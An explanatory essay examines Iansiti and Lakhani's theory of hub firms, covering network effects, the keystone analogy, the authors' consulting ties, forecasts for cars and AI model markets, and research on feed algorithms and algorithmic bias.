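# Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani on hub firms, market concentration and the ethics of digital scale

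## The authors and the idea they started from

A "hub economy" is one in which a few companies with very large digital networks stand between most other businesses and their customers. Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani, professors at Harvard Business School, described it in *Managing Our Hub Economy*, a 2017 article in Harvard Business Review, and again in their 2020 book *Competing in the Age of AI*. They named eight such companies: Alibaba, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent. Both texts rest on the claim that digital networks concentrate data, profit and power in these firms, and that the people who run them therefore owe something to everyone who depends on the network. Iansiti and Lakhani did not think anyone could reverse the concentration ("We believe not"). In the book they turned to how a firm works internally. They described what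 they call a digital operating model, in which software and algorithms carry out the main tasks in place of employees, and the harm that such a firm can do because of its scale.

Iansiti took a doctorate in physics at Harvard, joined its business school in 1989 and studied how companies manage research and development before turning to platforms and "business ecosystems", the networks of suppliers, partners and customers that surround a product. Lakhani worked at GE Healthcare and the Boston Consulting Group, took a doctorate in management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and became known for research on open-source programmers and on contests that invite a crowd to solve a technical problem. He joined Harvard in 2006 and founded a laboratory there that ran such contests with NASA. In their joint work, the account of what hub firms owe their networks builds on Iansiti's earlier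 writing, and several of the counterweights that the article recommends (the Linux operating system, the Firefox browser, the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap) belong to Lakhani's field.

### The basic terms, with a phone as the example

Apple's iOS and Google's Android each connect phone owners with app developers. The developers are *complementors*, businesses whose products run on or sell through another firm's platform. A system with many phone owners attracts developers, whose apps then attract more phone owners. This is a *network effect*, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people or businesses use it. By January 2015, Apple's App Store offered 1.4 million apps and had generated $25 billion for developers, according to *Pipelines Platforms and the New Rules of Strategy*.

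A phone operating system has *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that each added user or unit of data raises the firm's advantage instead of adding less and less. Most companies do not grow this way. A carmaker needs a certain size to be efficient, but beyond that size more customers give it no particular edge, so many carmakers can coexist. Increasing returns can make a market *tip*, or shift from several competitors to one or a few. Iansiti and Lakhani give the example of mobile phones. A dozen or so large manufacturers once competed on hardware and made healthy profits. Then iOS and Android arrived, and buyers began to choose a phone for its apps. The market tipped to these two systems rather than to a monopoly, and by 2017, according to the article, Motorola, Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm had left the business. Other companies went on selling phones under the Motorola and Nokia names,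 but those phones ran Android.

A developer who writes an app for both iPhone and Android is *multihoming*, or using several competing platforms at once. Few phone owners do the same, since most carry one phone. The developer therefore needs both systems, and must reach iPhone owners on Apple's terms and Android owners largely on Google's. Iansiti and Lakhani call this position a *competitive bottleneck*, meaning control of access to customers whom other firms cannot reach another way. They also recommend multihoming as a remedy for hub power, and their best example is ride-hailing, where both drivers and passengers compare Uber with Lyft. The phone example suggests, though they do not say so, that multihoming protects complementors such as app developers from dependence on a single hub but weakens the bottleneck only when customers multihome too.

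A *hub firm* is a company whose digital network connects so many users and businesses that others must go through it to reach customers. Agranat (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Hubs*, uses "hub" differently, to mean a highly connected participant that rival platforms try to win from one another. In the phone market, a hugely popular app would be a hub in Agranat's sense, while Apple would be a hub firm in Iansiti and Lakhani's sense.

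The ethical argument starts with how the gains divide between a hub and its complementors. Iansiti and Lakhani wrote that Google and Apple take most of the value in mobile phones and that most app developers and outside manufacturers get a share that is "generally modest at best". The App Store figures fit that description. The $25 billion total, spread over 1.4 million apps, comes to a little under $18,000 an app for the store's first six and a half years, and the typical app earned less than that because a few very successful ones pull the average up.

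### The keystone idea

Iansiti was thinking about the duties of central firms long before the hub economy had a name. The business writer James F. Moore brought the language of ecology into management with *Predators and Prey* (1993), in an issue of Harvard Business Review that also carried an article by Iansiti on research and development. In 2004 Iansiti and Roy Levien, a consultant, developed the analogy into a theory of strategy. They set it out in a long paper, *Keystones and Dominators*, in a Harvard Business Review article, *Strategy as ecology*, and in a book, *The Keystone Advantage*. In their 2020 book, Iansiti and Lakhani credit the concept to themselves, but Lakhani had no part in *The Keystone Advantage*.

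In biology, a keystone species has a much larger effect on its surroundings than its numbers would suggest. Iansiti and Levien used the sea otters of the Pacific Northwest as an example. Otters eat sea urchins, so when the otters declined, the urchins multiplied and grazed down the kelp, and the fish and other animals that depended on the kelp declined too. When otters returned, so did the kelp and much of the rest. The opposite case is purple loosestrife, an invasive plant that has taken over many North American wetlands, leaving little else growing there.

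In business, a keystone firm supplies something that many others can build on, and leaves most of the building to them. The two main examples in *Rethinking Networks*, the first chapter of *The Keystone Advantage*, are Microsoft and Walmart. Windows gave programmers a standard set of interfaces, so they did not have to write separately for each make of computer. Walmart's Retail Link system gave suppliers real-time sales data, which let them match production to demand. In a magazine column, *Ecosystems Key to Success* (2004), Iansiti added Dell, which owned few assets and coordinated the work of its suppliers.

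The argument for behaving this way is based on self-interest. A hub earns its money from what its partners produce, and partners invest only where they can expect a return. If the hub takes too much of the proceeds, or does all the profitable work itself, partners stop investing and new products stop coming. A rival network with more varied members then overtakes it, and the hub declines with its partners. Leavy (2005), in *Building healthier business networks*, a favorable review of the book, says that keystones share the wealth because it is good strategy, not out of altruism.

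A firm at the center of a network can go wrong in two ways. A *dominator* takes over the network's work. IBM in the early 1960s made every component of its mainframes and sold nearly every service customers needed, which left outside firms little to add. A *hub landlord* leaves the work to others but keeps so much of the proceeds that they cannot thrive. The book's chapter on this strategy, *Landlords and Dominators*, opens with the energy trader Enron under the heading "Value Thief". Leavy, reviewing the book, calls Enron a "value dominator" and IBM a "physical dominator", so the landlord and the value dominator seem to be two names for one strategy. Enron is an awkward example because accounting fraud had so much to do with its collapse. Yahoo and AOL around 2000 are clearer examples. Both could steer visitors to other websites, and according to Iansiti and Levien they charged many millions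 of dollars for it, on terms that ruined the business models of the young internet companies that paid. When those companies failed, Yahoo and AOL suffered too.

Most firms in any network are neither keystones nor dominators. Iansiti and Levien called them niche players, specialists that rely on someone else's platform, and judged the health of a network largely by how they fare. They proposed measuring that health by productivity (how well the network turns new technology into cheaper or better products), robustness (how many members survive a shock) and niche creation (how many valuable new kinds of business appear). Niche creation also distinguishes a keystone from a dominator. Both may enter new lines of business, but a keystone's growth opens more niches than it fills. Suppose a company is active in 10 of the 100 product categories in its network and enters five more. If the network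 meanwhile grows to 200 categories, the company's share falls from 10 percent to 7.5 percent, and it has acted as a keystone. If the network stays at 100, its share rises to 15 percent, and it has acted as a dominator.

The test is easy to state but hard to apply, because the answer depends on how an analyst draws the categories. Microsoft is an example. Leavy reported from the book that the company's share of the software sector's market value had rarely exceeded 40 percent, against 80 percent for IBM's share of computing in the 1970s, and took this as typical of a keystone. But 40 percent is still far larger than the sea otter's share of its ecosystem. Iansiti and Levien wrote that they were not claiming that industries are ecosystems, and that evidence for the framework had to come from business.

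Some of that evidence now counts against them. They expected dominators to be overtaken in the long run and gave the example of Apple, which had built its own hardware and software, refused for years to license its operating system, and lost to the looser alliance of Microsoft, Intel and IBM. Three years later Apple released the iPhone, again with its own hardware and an unlicensed operating system, and by 2017 Iansiti was listing the company among the world's hub firms. The case only partly refutes their forecast, because Apple opened the iPhone to outside developers in 2008 and so behaved like a keystone toward them while remaining a dominator in hardware. The forecast is also very difficult to prove wrong, because it gave no date and a firm can combine both types.

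A larger change between 2004 and 2017 concerned "choke points". In 2004 Iansiti and Levien listed as a fallacy the worry that central firms occupy them and hold back innovation or the flow of value. They reasoned that a keystone that obstructed its network would risk losing out to a more vigorous one. By 2017 choke points, now called competitive bottlenecks, were central to Iansiti and Lakhani's article, which said that Google could "exact a toll on transactions". The earlier argument assumed that competition between networks would restrain the hub. Few rival networks remain in a market that has tipped, so the self-interested case for sharing is much weaker where the hub is strongest. Iansiti and Lakhani still derived hub firms' duties from the keystone analogy, but they pointed to other pressures in place of competition, chiefly regulators and an angry public.

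### The authors' ties to the firms they discuss

Iansiti and Lakhani disclose in one sentence of the article that they both "work or have worked with some of the firms mentioned", but they don't name the firms. Their disclosures at the back of *Competing in the Age of AI* are much fuller, though they omit dates and sums. Both men had consulted for many of the companies in the book, either on their own or with Keystone Strategy, a consultancy that Iansiti co-founded and chairs. The named clients include Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Alphabet, Uber, General Electric and Comcast. Four of the eight hub firms in the 2017 article are on that list. So are two of the companies the article held up as examples of how a traditional business can respond, General Electric for its Predix industrial platform and Comcast for Xfinity.

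Iansiti had also served as an expert in legal matters for Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, and for the US Department of Justice and European competition authorities. Lakhani sat on the board of Mozilla Corporation, the maker of Firefox. His laboratory had received a faculty research award from Google and money from the Linux Foundation and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The article praises Linux and Mozilla.

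Other ties do not appear in the disclosures. In 2009 Iansiti published a book, *One Strategy*, with Steven Sinofsky, then a senior executive at Microsoft. The 2004 paper's figures on Microsoft's network, 38,338 partner firms sorted by type, came from Microsoft. By the time of Leavy's review, Iansiti and his co-author on the keystone theory had founded firms named after it, Keystone Strategy and Keystone Advantage LLC. Keystone, a consultancy whose clients include hub firms, later posted a summary of the hub economy article on its blog, with a contact form and a promise of "the insights you need to stay ahead", so the article helps to advertise the firm.

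None of this affects whether the central claims are true, and researchers with no clients in the industry can study whether network effects tip markets. The texts also don't read like advocacy for the clients. Iansiti and Lakhani warned that digital technology threatens to make business more monopolistic, criticized Uber's treatment of its drivers and riders, and wrote that Microsoft had lost ground to Linux because it neglected its own software ecosystem. Work for both defendants and enforcers also makes it less plausible that the writing simply serves clients' interests.

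The authors' ties to firms matter more where readers have to take their word. According to the disclosures, the book's insights and examples come from the authors' experience with firms, so some of the evidence comes from the same relationships that create the conflict of interest, and outsiders cannot inspect it. Readers may also wonder whether the ties affected what the authors chose to emphasize. In the 2017 article, they called Facebook's response to false news encouraging, and they placed hope in the good sense of hub firms' leaders without discussing whether to break the firms up.

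The clearest example is how the 2004 paper treats Netscape. Microsoft's campaign against Netscape's browser was central to the US government's antitrust case, and in 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. Iansiti and Levien mentioned Netscape in a footnote, as a firm that had arguably "set up shop" too close to the advancing edge of Microsoft's platform. They counted Microsoft's own browser, whose components other software companies could reuse, among the company's services to the ecosystem.

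## How hub firms gain power, as argued in 2017

Iansiti and Lakhani explained the rise of hub firms with three principles. They used Moore's law to explain why digital technology has spread into every industry, and Metcalfe's law to explain why larger networks are more valuable. They drew on the work of the physicist Albert-László Barabási to explain why a few points in a network gain far more connections than the rest. They also argued that a highly connected firm in one market can use its position to take over another.

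### The three principles

Iansiti and Lakhani took Moore's law to mean that computer processing power doubles about every two years, a 32-fold increase in a decade. As computing improves, software takes over work that people used to do, and digital competitors can enter nearly every industry. The law does little to determine which firms win, because small firms can buy better computers too.

The article introduces concentration with Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard. It states the law loosely, saying that a network's value increases with its number of users. In the usual version, value grows with the square of the number of users, n², because n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and every pair is assumed to be worth the same.

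Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, called this a significant overestimate and proposed n log n instead. One can reach their formula by supposing that a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The value of each user's contacts then adds up to roughly log n, which gives n log n for all n users. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's law is wrong*, pointed out that the older formula had reassured investors, because value seemed to rise with the square of the number of users while costs rose at most in proportion to the number of users.

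How well a smaller rival can compete depends heavily on which formula holds. Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 users and a rival has 500,000. Each of the rival's users gets half as much value as each of the hub's under Metcalfe's law, but about 95 percent as much under n log n. In the second case, a slightly better product or a lower price could make up the difference.

*Metcalfe's Law*, a commentary on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls the case for the lower estimate poor and cites Facebook and Tencent as companies whose value has grown much as Metcalfe guessed. But a company's value can outpace its user numbers for other reasons, such as better advertising technology, so the growth of two very successful firms is weak evidence of how much their users gain from one another. Chapter 6 of *Competing in the Age of AI* mentions n², n log n and simple proportion, and treats the choice among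 them as secondary. The choice matters for tipping, however, because if total value is merely proportional to n, each user gets as much from a small network as from a large one, and there is no network effect.

The third principle concerns who gets the connections. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert studied networks such as web pages joined by links and film actors joined by shared films. Most members, or nodes, had few links, and a small number had a great many. Barabási and Albert explained this by combining growth with *preferential attachment*, the tendency of newcomers to link to nodes that already have many links. In their model, one node joins at each step and brings a fixed number of links. A node with 20 links is twice as likely to receive a given new link as a node with 10. When they removed the preference, the highly connected nodes disappeared.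 When they removed growth instead, the network gained links until every node was linked to every other.

After t steps the network has about mt links, and therefore 2mt link ends. A node with k links holds k/2mt of those ends, so it gains new links at a rate of m × k/2mt, or k/2t, per step. It follows that a node which joined at step tᵢ has, on average,

k = m × √(t/tᵢ)

links. Take a network of 1,000,000 nodes in which each newcomer brings two links. The 100th arrival has about 2 × √10,000 = 200 links, and the 10,000th has about 2 × √100 = 20. The earlier node has ten times as many links although the two differ only in when they joined.

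### Does a network with hubs have a winner?

Iansiti and Lakhani used this result to explain a "winner-take-all world", but the model does not produce one, because the leading node's share of all links shrinks as the network grows. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* (2000), calculated that this share falls as 1/√t. The oldest node would remain the largest, but it would be connected by about 10 percent of links in a network of 100 nodes, 1 percent at 10,000 nodes and 0.1 percent at 1,000,000.

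A single winner emerges only when the feedback is stronger. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000), Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz varied how strongly new nodes prefer well-connected ones. If a node with twice as many links as another is four times as likely to get the next one, a single node ends up connected to nearly all the others. If it is less than twice as likely, very large hubs become rare. Barabási and Albert's pattern appears only when it is exactly twice as likely, so that a node's chance of getting a new link is proportional to the number it already has.

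Bianconi and Barabási found another way a network can produce a single winner. They gave each node a "fitness", which for a company could mean the quality of its products, and had new nodes form links based on both fitness and existing links. A fitter latecomer can then overtake older nodes, as Google overtook earlier search engines. In most versions of this model, the fittest node's share of links still shrinks as the network grows. But with some distributions of fitness, it keeps a fixed share no matter how large the network becomes. They suggested Microsoft's hold on operating systems as a real example. Barabási had thus described winner-take-all as a special case 17 years before the Harvard Business Review article used his work to support a general rule.

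Observers may not be able to tell which kind of network they are seeing. According to *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (2008), when new nodes' preference for well-connected nodes is only slightly stronger than proportional, a network can show Barabási and Albert's pattern for a very long time before one node takes over. A market with several large hubs might therefore be stable, or it might be moving toward a single dominant hub.

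Researchers also disagree about how common the pattern is. A network is "scale-free" if the number of nodes with k links falls as a fixed power of k. In Barabási and Albert's model it falls as 1/k³, so nodes with 200 links are a thousandth as common as nodes with 20. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) compared this kind of curve with alternatives on 927 data sets. Only 4 percent gave the strongest evidence of scale-free structure and 52 percent gave the weakest, and social networks were at best weakly scale-free. In reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) reports that many networks fit the pattern once the analysis allows for their limited size.

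This dispute matters less to the hub economy than it might seem, because even the skeptics accept that real networks have hubs, as Agranat observes. A bigger problem for Iansiti and Lakhani is Broido and Clauset's further point that many different processes can produce the same distribution of links, so the presence of hubs is poor evidence that preferential attachment created them. The 927 data sets covered biological, informational, social, technological and transport networks, with no separate category for firms and their customers.

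Barabási's work gives a good reason to expect unequal networks, but the claim that markets tip has to rest on increasing returns, which Iansiti and Lakhani argue for separately. On an advertising platform, more users attract more ads, and more ads allow better targeting, which makes each ad worth more. The strength of this feedback varies by market and can't be determined from physics. The models also assume that links are permanent, even though customers can leave.

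Agranat's theory of competition starts from the fact that hubs, the most connected users, can leave a platform, and that some take many others with them. Removing as few as 5 to 15 percent of the hubs can break a scale-free network apart, so a rival platform does not need to win over most users. In the early 2010s YouTube had about 95 percent of video game viewing. Twitch, a live-streaming service, identified some 200 streamers with a real following, asked what they needed and built it, and by 2014 it led in live game streaming. Here the hubs are the streamers, and the hub firm is YouTube's owner. Agranat and Gal (2026), in *Hub Power and Hub(uses)*, extend the idea to the largest merchants on shopping sites and the big publishers on e-book platforms, which suggests that some complementors can bargain with a hub firm even if most cannot. Twitch is weaker evidence against the hub economy as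 a whole, because Amazon, another of the eight hub firms, bought it in 2014 and so gained the share YouTube had lost in that one market.

### The digital domino effect

The 2017 article covers the whole economy because Iansiti and Lakhani argue that hubs spread from one industry to another, which they call a "digital domino effect". A hub with many users and a lot of data in one industry enters a second industry and connects that industry to the bottleneck the hub already controls. Firms that used to compete on products then have to compete with a network.

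The main example is Ant Financial, which grew out of Alibaba's payment service. Ant used records of what people bought and sold on Alibaba's sites to help judge who would repay a loan. The loans let shoppers buy more on those sites and let merchants stock more goods, which produced more records. By 2017 Ant was three years old and had over half a billion users. In chapter 6 of their book, Iansiti and Lakhani call this kind of move *network bridging* and give it as the main reason Amazon and Alibaba enter so many markets. The article's other case is the smartphone market, where competition shifted from hardware to app networks.

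For this domino effect to reach a new industry, the hub's existing users or data must be useful there, and the industry must itself have increasing returns. The article's list of affected sectors suggests that the second condition often fails. The list includes Spotify in music, Netflix in home entertainment, and Paytm, Ingenico and Wealthfront in finance, none of which is among the eight hub firms. Iansiti and Lakhani concede in their book that streaming services like Netflix have weak network effects, since viewers can easily subscribe to several. Governments can also intervene, as Chinese regulators did when they halted Ant's stock market listing in November 2020 and later made the company restructure.

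### The counterweights

Although Iansiti and Lakhani thought the trend was irreversible, they believed other companies could limit the power of hubs. Their most general advice was to multihome, or work with several competing hubs at once. Sonos, for example, made its speakers work with as many music services as possible, and retailers accepted several mobile payment systems. Chapter 6 of the book describes how hubs discourage this. Uber arranged car leases for drivers who gave enough Uber rides, and Amazon charges merchants more to ship orders that come from other sites.

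According to the book, Apple and Google find it hard to make money from app developers because developers multihome, meaning they write for both systems. But according to the article, both companies earn billions from other firms' apps. The article is more convincing here, since most phone owners use only one of the two systems.

Another suggestion was to support a weaker platform, as Deutsche Telekom did when it chose Microsoft over Amazon as its cloud computing partner in Central Europe, though this only moved business from one hub firm to another. Iansiti and Lakhani also recommended open-source software and other joint projects, such as Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects recordings from volunteers so that anyone can build speech recognition. Their chief examples were Linux, which IBM and Hewlett-Packard backed against Windows, and Firefox, which they credited with breaking Microsoft's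 grip on web browsing. Open source did weaken Microsoft and remove its bottleneck, but it also made it easier for Google, another hub firm, to create its own. Google built Android on Linux, and its Chrome browser came to dominate the market that Firefox had opened.

The boldest option was to become a hub. General Electric tried this with Predix, a platform meant to collect and analyze data from industrial machines, but Iansiti and Lakhani concede in their 2020 book that it failed. In 2017, GE gave up its plan to run Predix from its own data centers and turned to Amazon and Microsoft, hub firms it had meant to compete with. Predix may have struggled partly because industrial data do not combine well. For example, readings from a jet engine are of little use to someone who runs a gas turbine.

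### What the authors changed after 2017

The book calls this kind of division *network clustering*, meaning that a network consists of local groups whose members care little about the other groups. With Feng Zhu, Xinxin Li and Ehsan Valavi, the authors modeled Uber and Airbnb and found that clustering strongly affects how long a platform can hold its lead. A rider in Boston gains nothing from drivers in San Francisco, so a rival can challenge Uber one city at a time. Airbnb's guests want rooms in other cities, so a rival has to be present in many places at once. Clusters can also form around a disease or a sports team.

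Agranat reaches the opposite conclusion about Uber, arguing that network effects protect it fully because it has no star drivers whom a competitor could lure away. Neither view has clearly proved right. Lyft survived as a national competitor, as one would expect from clustering and multihoming. But the book also predicted that Uber's core business would stay unprofitable for the foreseeable future unless it learned a great deal from its data, and Uber reported its first full-year operating profit for 2023. By then, food delivery, one of the extensions the book recommended, had become a large part of the company.

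In the book, Iansiti and Lakhani write that *The Keystone Advantage* underestimated how much data would add to the power of hubs. But they also write that most algorithms become more accurate only in proportion to the square root of the amount of data, and that the gains eventually stop. By that rule, a firm needs four times the data to double its accuracy. They respond that a firm running many algorithms can combine their gains, and that rare data, such as images of an unusual tumor, protect a firm better than pictures of cats and dogs.

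Iansiti went further in two Harvard working papers of 2021. *The Value of Data and Its Impact on Competition* disputes that having more data automatically gives a firm a lead its rivals cannot close. *Assessing the Strength of Network Effects in Social Network Platforms* argues that network effects vary in strength and need not make a market tip. These papers and chapter 6 considerably soften the 2017 article's claim that markets with increasing returns "will, over time, tip toward a narrow set of players". In the later work, the outcome depends on clustering, multihoming and the kind of data involved. This position fits the evidence better, but it is also more convenient for large platforms facing regulators, and Iansiti had worked for companies including Facebook.

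### The forecast for cars

The article's test case was the car industry. Iansiti and Lakhani wrote that Americans spend almost an hour a day commuting. If cars drove themselves, they reasoned, access to people during that hour could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, though they showed no calculation. They expected Alphabet and Apple to capture this value first because both already had maps and advertising networks. An advertisement might carry a "Drive there" button that sent the car to the shop. They also expected cars to become harder to tell apart and carmakers to lose their price premiums.

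Hub firms did enter the car industry, though mostly by selling rides. Apple canceled its own car project in February 2024. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. It buys its vehicles from carmakers such as Jaguar, which fits the prediction that the vehicle would matter less than the software. Amazon owns a competitor, Zoox, and Baidu runs driverless taxis in China, so three of the eight hub firms are in the business. However, few commuters own a car that leaves them free to look at advertisements. Driverless taxis are also a clustered business, since an operator has to win permission and build a fleet in each city.

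In ordinary cars, technology companies and carmakers have competed to control the dashboard screen. Apple's CarPlay and Google's Android Auto show a phone's apps there, and Apple said in 2022 that 79 percent of American buyers would consider only a car that worked with CarPlay. That is close to the bottleneck the article described. General Motors still announced in 2023 that it would drop both systems from its future electric cars, and in 2025 its chief executive, Mary Barra, said gasoline models would eventually follow. GM wanted to control the screen and sell its own services there, but its replacement runs on Google's software and comes with Google Maps, so the policy shuts out Apple much more than Google.

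The carmakers' joint defenses had mixed results. The mapping company Here, which Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler bought together, is still in business and has added shareholders including Bosch and Mitsubishi. Yet Mercedes-Benz, as Daimler is now called, agreed in 2023 to build its navigation with Google's map data. OpenCar, the dashboard system that carmakers could control themselves, never became a serious alternative to CarPlay and Android Auto. The article was right that hub firms would gain a place inside the car. Its larger prediction, that they would take most of the industry's profit, depended on widespread private self-driving cars and remains untested.

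### Do AI models tip?

Language models are a newer test of the theory. Neither Iansiti nor Lakhani seems to have said publicly whether the 2017 argument applies to the companies that make them. By their criteria, the case for tipping is mixed. One person's use of a model does little directly for other users, so network effects are weak. Learning effects could be stronger if developers use data from users to improve their models. Either way, the high cost of training favors large companies.

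The evidence so far shows a good deal of multihoming. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, reports that business customers use several providers at once, probably because their experience with earlier technologies made them fear being locked in. The economist Andrey Fradkin found a similar pattern in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models through one connection. Apps there commonly used more than one model, and new models gained users within weeks. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch easily, so the figures probably overstate how much other customers switch.

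Competitors have also stayed close in quality. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) compares models by benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On December 3, 2026, the best model anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models open to the public. If user data gave the leaders strongly increasing returns, the gap should be growing much larger. However, a small gap in quality does not guarantee an even market, because customers may never try the alternatives.

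The domino effect may therefore be a better guide to AI than tipping among the models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the 2017 list of hub firms, but Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. All three investors also rent out the computing power that AI companies need. According to *Contested Ground*, such ties between layers of the industry may be efficient, but they may also be a way to control access to essential inputs. Google and Microsoft can also put their own assistants into phones and office software that people already use. A business that buys models through a programming interface can switch between them easily, but a household that uses whatever assistant came with its phone is much closer to the single-homing customer on whom the competitive bottleneck depends.

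## The harms of digital scale, as described in 2020

In chapter 8 of *Competing in the Age of AI*, Iansiti and Lakhani argue that the features that let a digital operating model grow cheaply also spread its errors and abuses. A prejudiced loan officer can turn away only the applicants he or she sees, but lending software can serve another million applicants at almost no extra cost, and any flaw in it affects all of them. In chapter 9, they compare a firm without the old limits on growth to a car without brakes.

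Iansiti and Lakhani sort the harms into five categories: digital amplification, algorithmic bias, security, platform control and inequality. Many of their examples come from hub firms, but some come from older companies such as the credit bureau Equifax, because any firm that gathers data and connects to networks takes on some of the same risks.

### Amplification

A digital system can spread a prejudice or a falsehood even if nobody at the firm intends it. The book's best evidence comes from Airbnb. In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) created 20 guest accounts that differed only in the guest's name, ten with distinctively white names and ten with distinctively African American names. In July 2015 they wrote to about 6,400 hosts in five American cities, contacting each host from one account. Hosts accepted about 50 percent of the guests with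 white names and 42 percent of those with African American names, which made the second group about 16 percent less likely to be accepted.

The prejudice came from Airbnb's hosts, not from an algorithm. Airbnb contributed by showing hosts a guest's name, and often a photograph, before they decided whether to accept the booking. Expedia's sellers, however, agree in advance to accept anyone who books.

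Iansiti and Lakhani wrote that Airbnb "amplified" its hosts' bias, but the experiment by Edelman and colleagues did not test that, because it had no comparison group of landlords outside the site. They described the gap as similar to those others had found in hiring, lending and classified ads. In 2018 Airbnb began hiding guests' photographs until a host had accepted them. By the company's count for 2021, guests who appeared to be Black succeeded in 91.4 percent of their booking attempts, compared with 94.1 percent for guests who appeared to be white. The book also lists the lending site Kiva as a case of amplified bias, but its note cites a paper about American mortgages.

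The chapter's other main example is false information about vaccines. An algorithm rewarded for clicks learns to show people what they already like, and Iansiti and Lakhani feared that this would enclose them in echo chambers. They cited a study of 2.6 million Facebook users, in which people who read anti-vaccine posts mostly ignored dissenting ones. The study was observational, so it cannot separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices. Iansiti and Lakhani also reported that the number of Texas schoolchildren exempted from vaccination for nonmedical reasons had risen twentyfold since 2003. But Texas first allowed exemptions for reasons of conscience that year, so the count started from a very low base.

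Experiments that change people's feeds are better evidence. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. In related trials, they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

These results do not show that the algorithms are harmless. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for the others had no effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative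 activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect that has already happened. Neither switch changed affective polarization, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other.

Changing which posts the algorithm favors seems to affect that dislike, though only a little. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, moved hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X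 over six months. Together the rankings reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such rankings, partly because the study's software could not re-rank feeds in phone apps.

"Echo chamber" may also be the wrong description of these feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's ranking favored emotional posts hostile to the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users and found that the feed was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, explained in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For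 You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people respond to some posts out of anger and that platforms misread this as a wish for more. On this evidence, users see plenty of the other side, often in the posts that anger them most. Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted, and found that it reduced hostility but might strengthen echo chambers.

Iansiti and Lakhani believed that a firm which removes harmful content also serves its own long-term interest. It may lose money in the short term, however. Stalinski reports in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced the time people spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. Stray and colleagues had mixed results, with slightly less time spent on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

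People in the Stalinski experiment also wrote less toxic posts. This fits the argument in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) that people learn from ranking what to post, which changes what everyone can read. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people among millions would miss most of that effect.

### Algorithmic bias

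Iansiti and Lakhani divide algorithmic bias into two types. *Selection bias* arises when the training data do not represent the people or situations the algorithm will be applied to. *Labeling bias* arises when the people who label the data make mistakes or apply stereotypes.

Their main example of selection bias is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7 percent, while no product exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The book presents the 34.7 percent figure as if it applied to all three products, but Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 21 percent. Buolamwini suspected that the training sets contained too few darker-skinned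 faces, though the companies had not described their data.

Publicity brought quick improvement. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 percent at IBM, 4 percent at Face++ and under 2 percent at Microsoft. The original errors may also affect the Airbnb study's finding that hosts who had recently had a Black guest did not discriminate. Edelman and colleagues used Face++ to identify the race of hosts' past guests, with human raters for uncertain cases.

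Amazon's hiring tool fits Iansiti and Lakhani's category of selection bias less well. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the software on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A perfectly representative sample of Amazon's past applicants would also have been mostly male, so the problem was that the data reflected a past the company did not want to repeat. The book says the tool was used to screen applicants, but Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate anyone.

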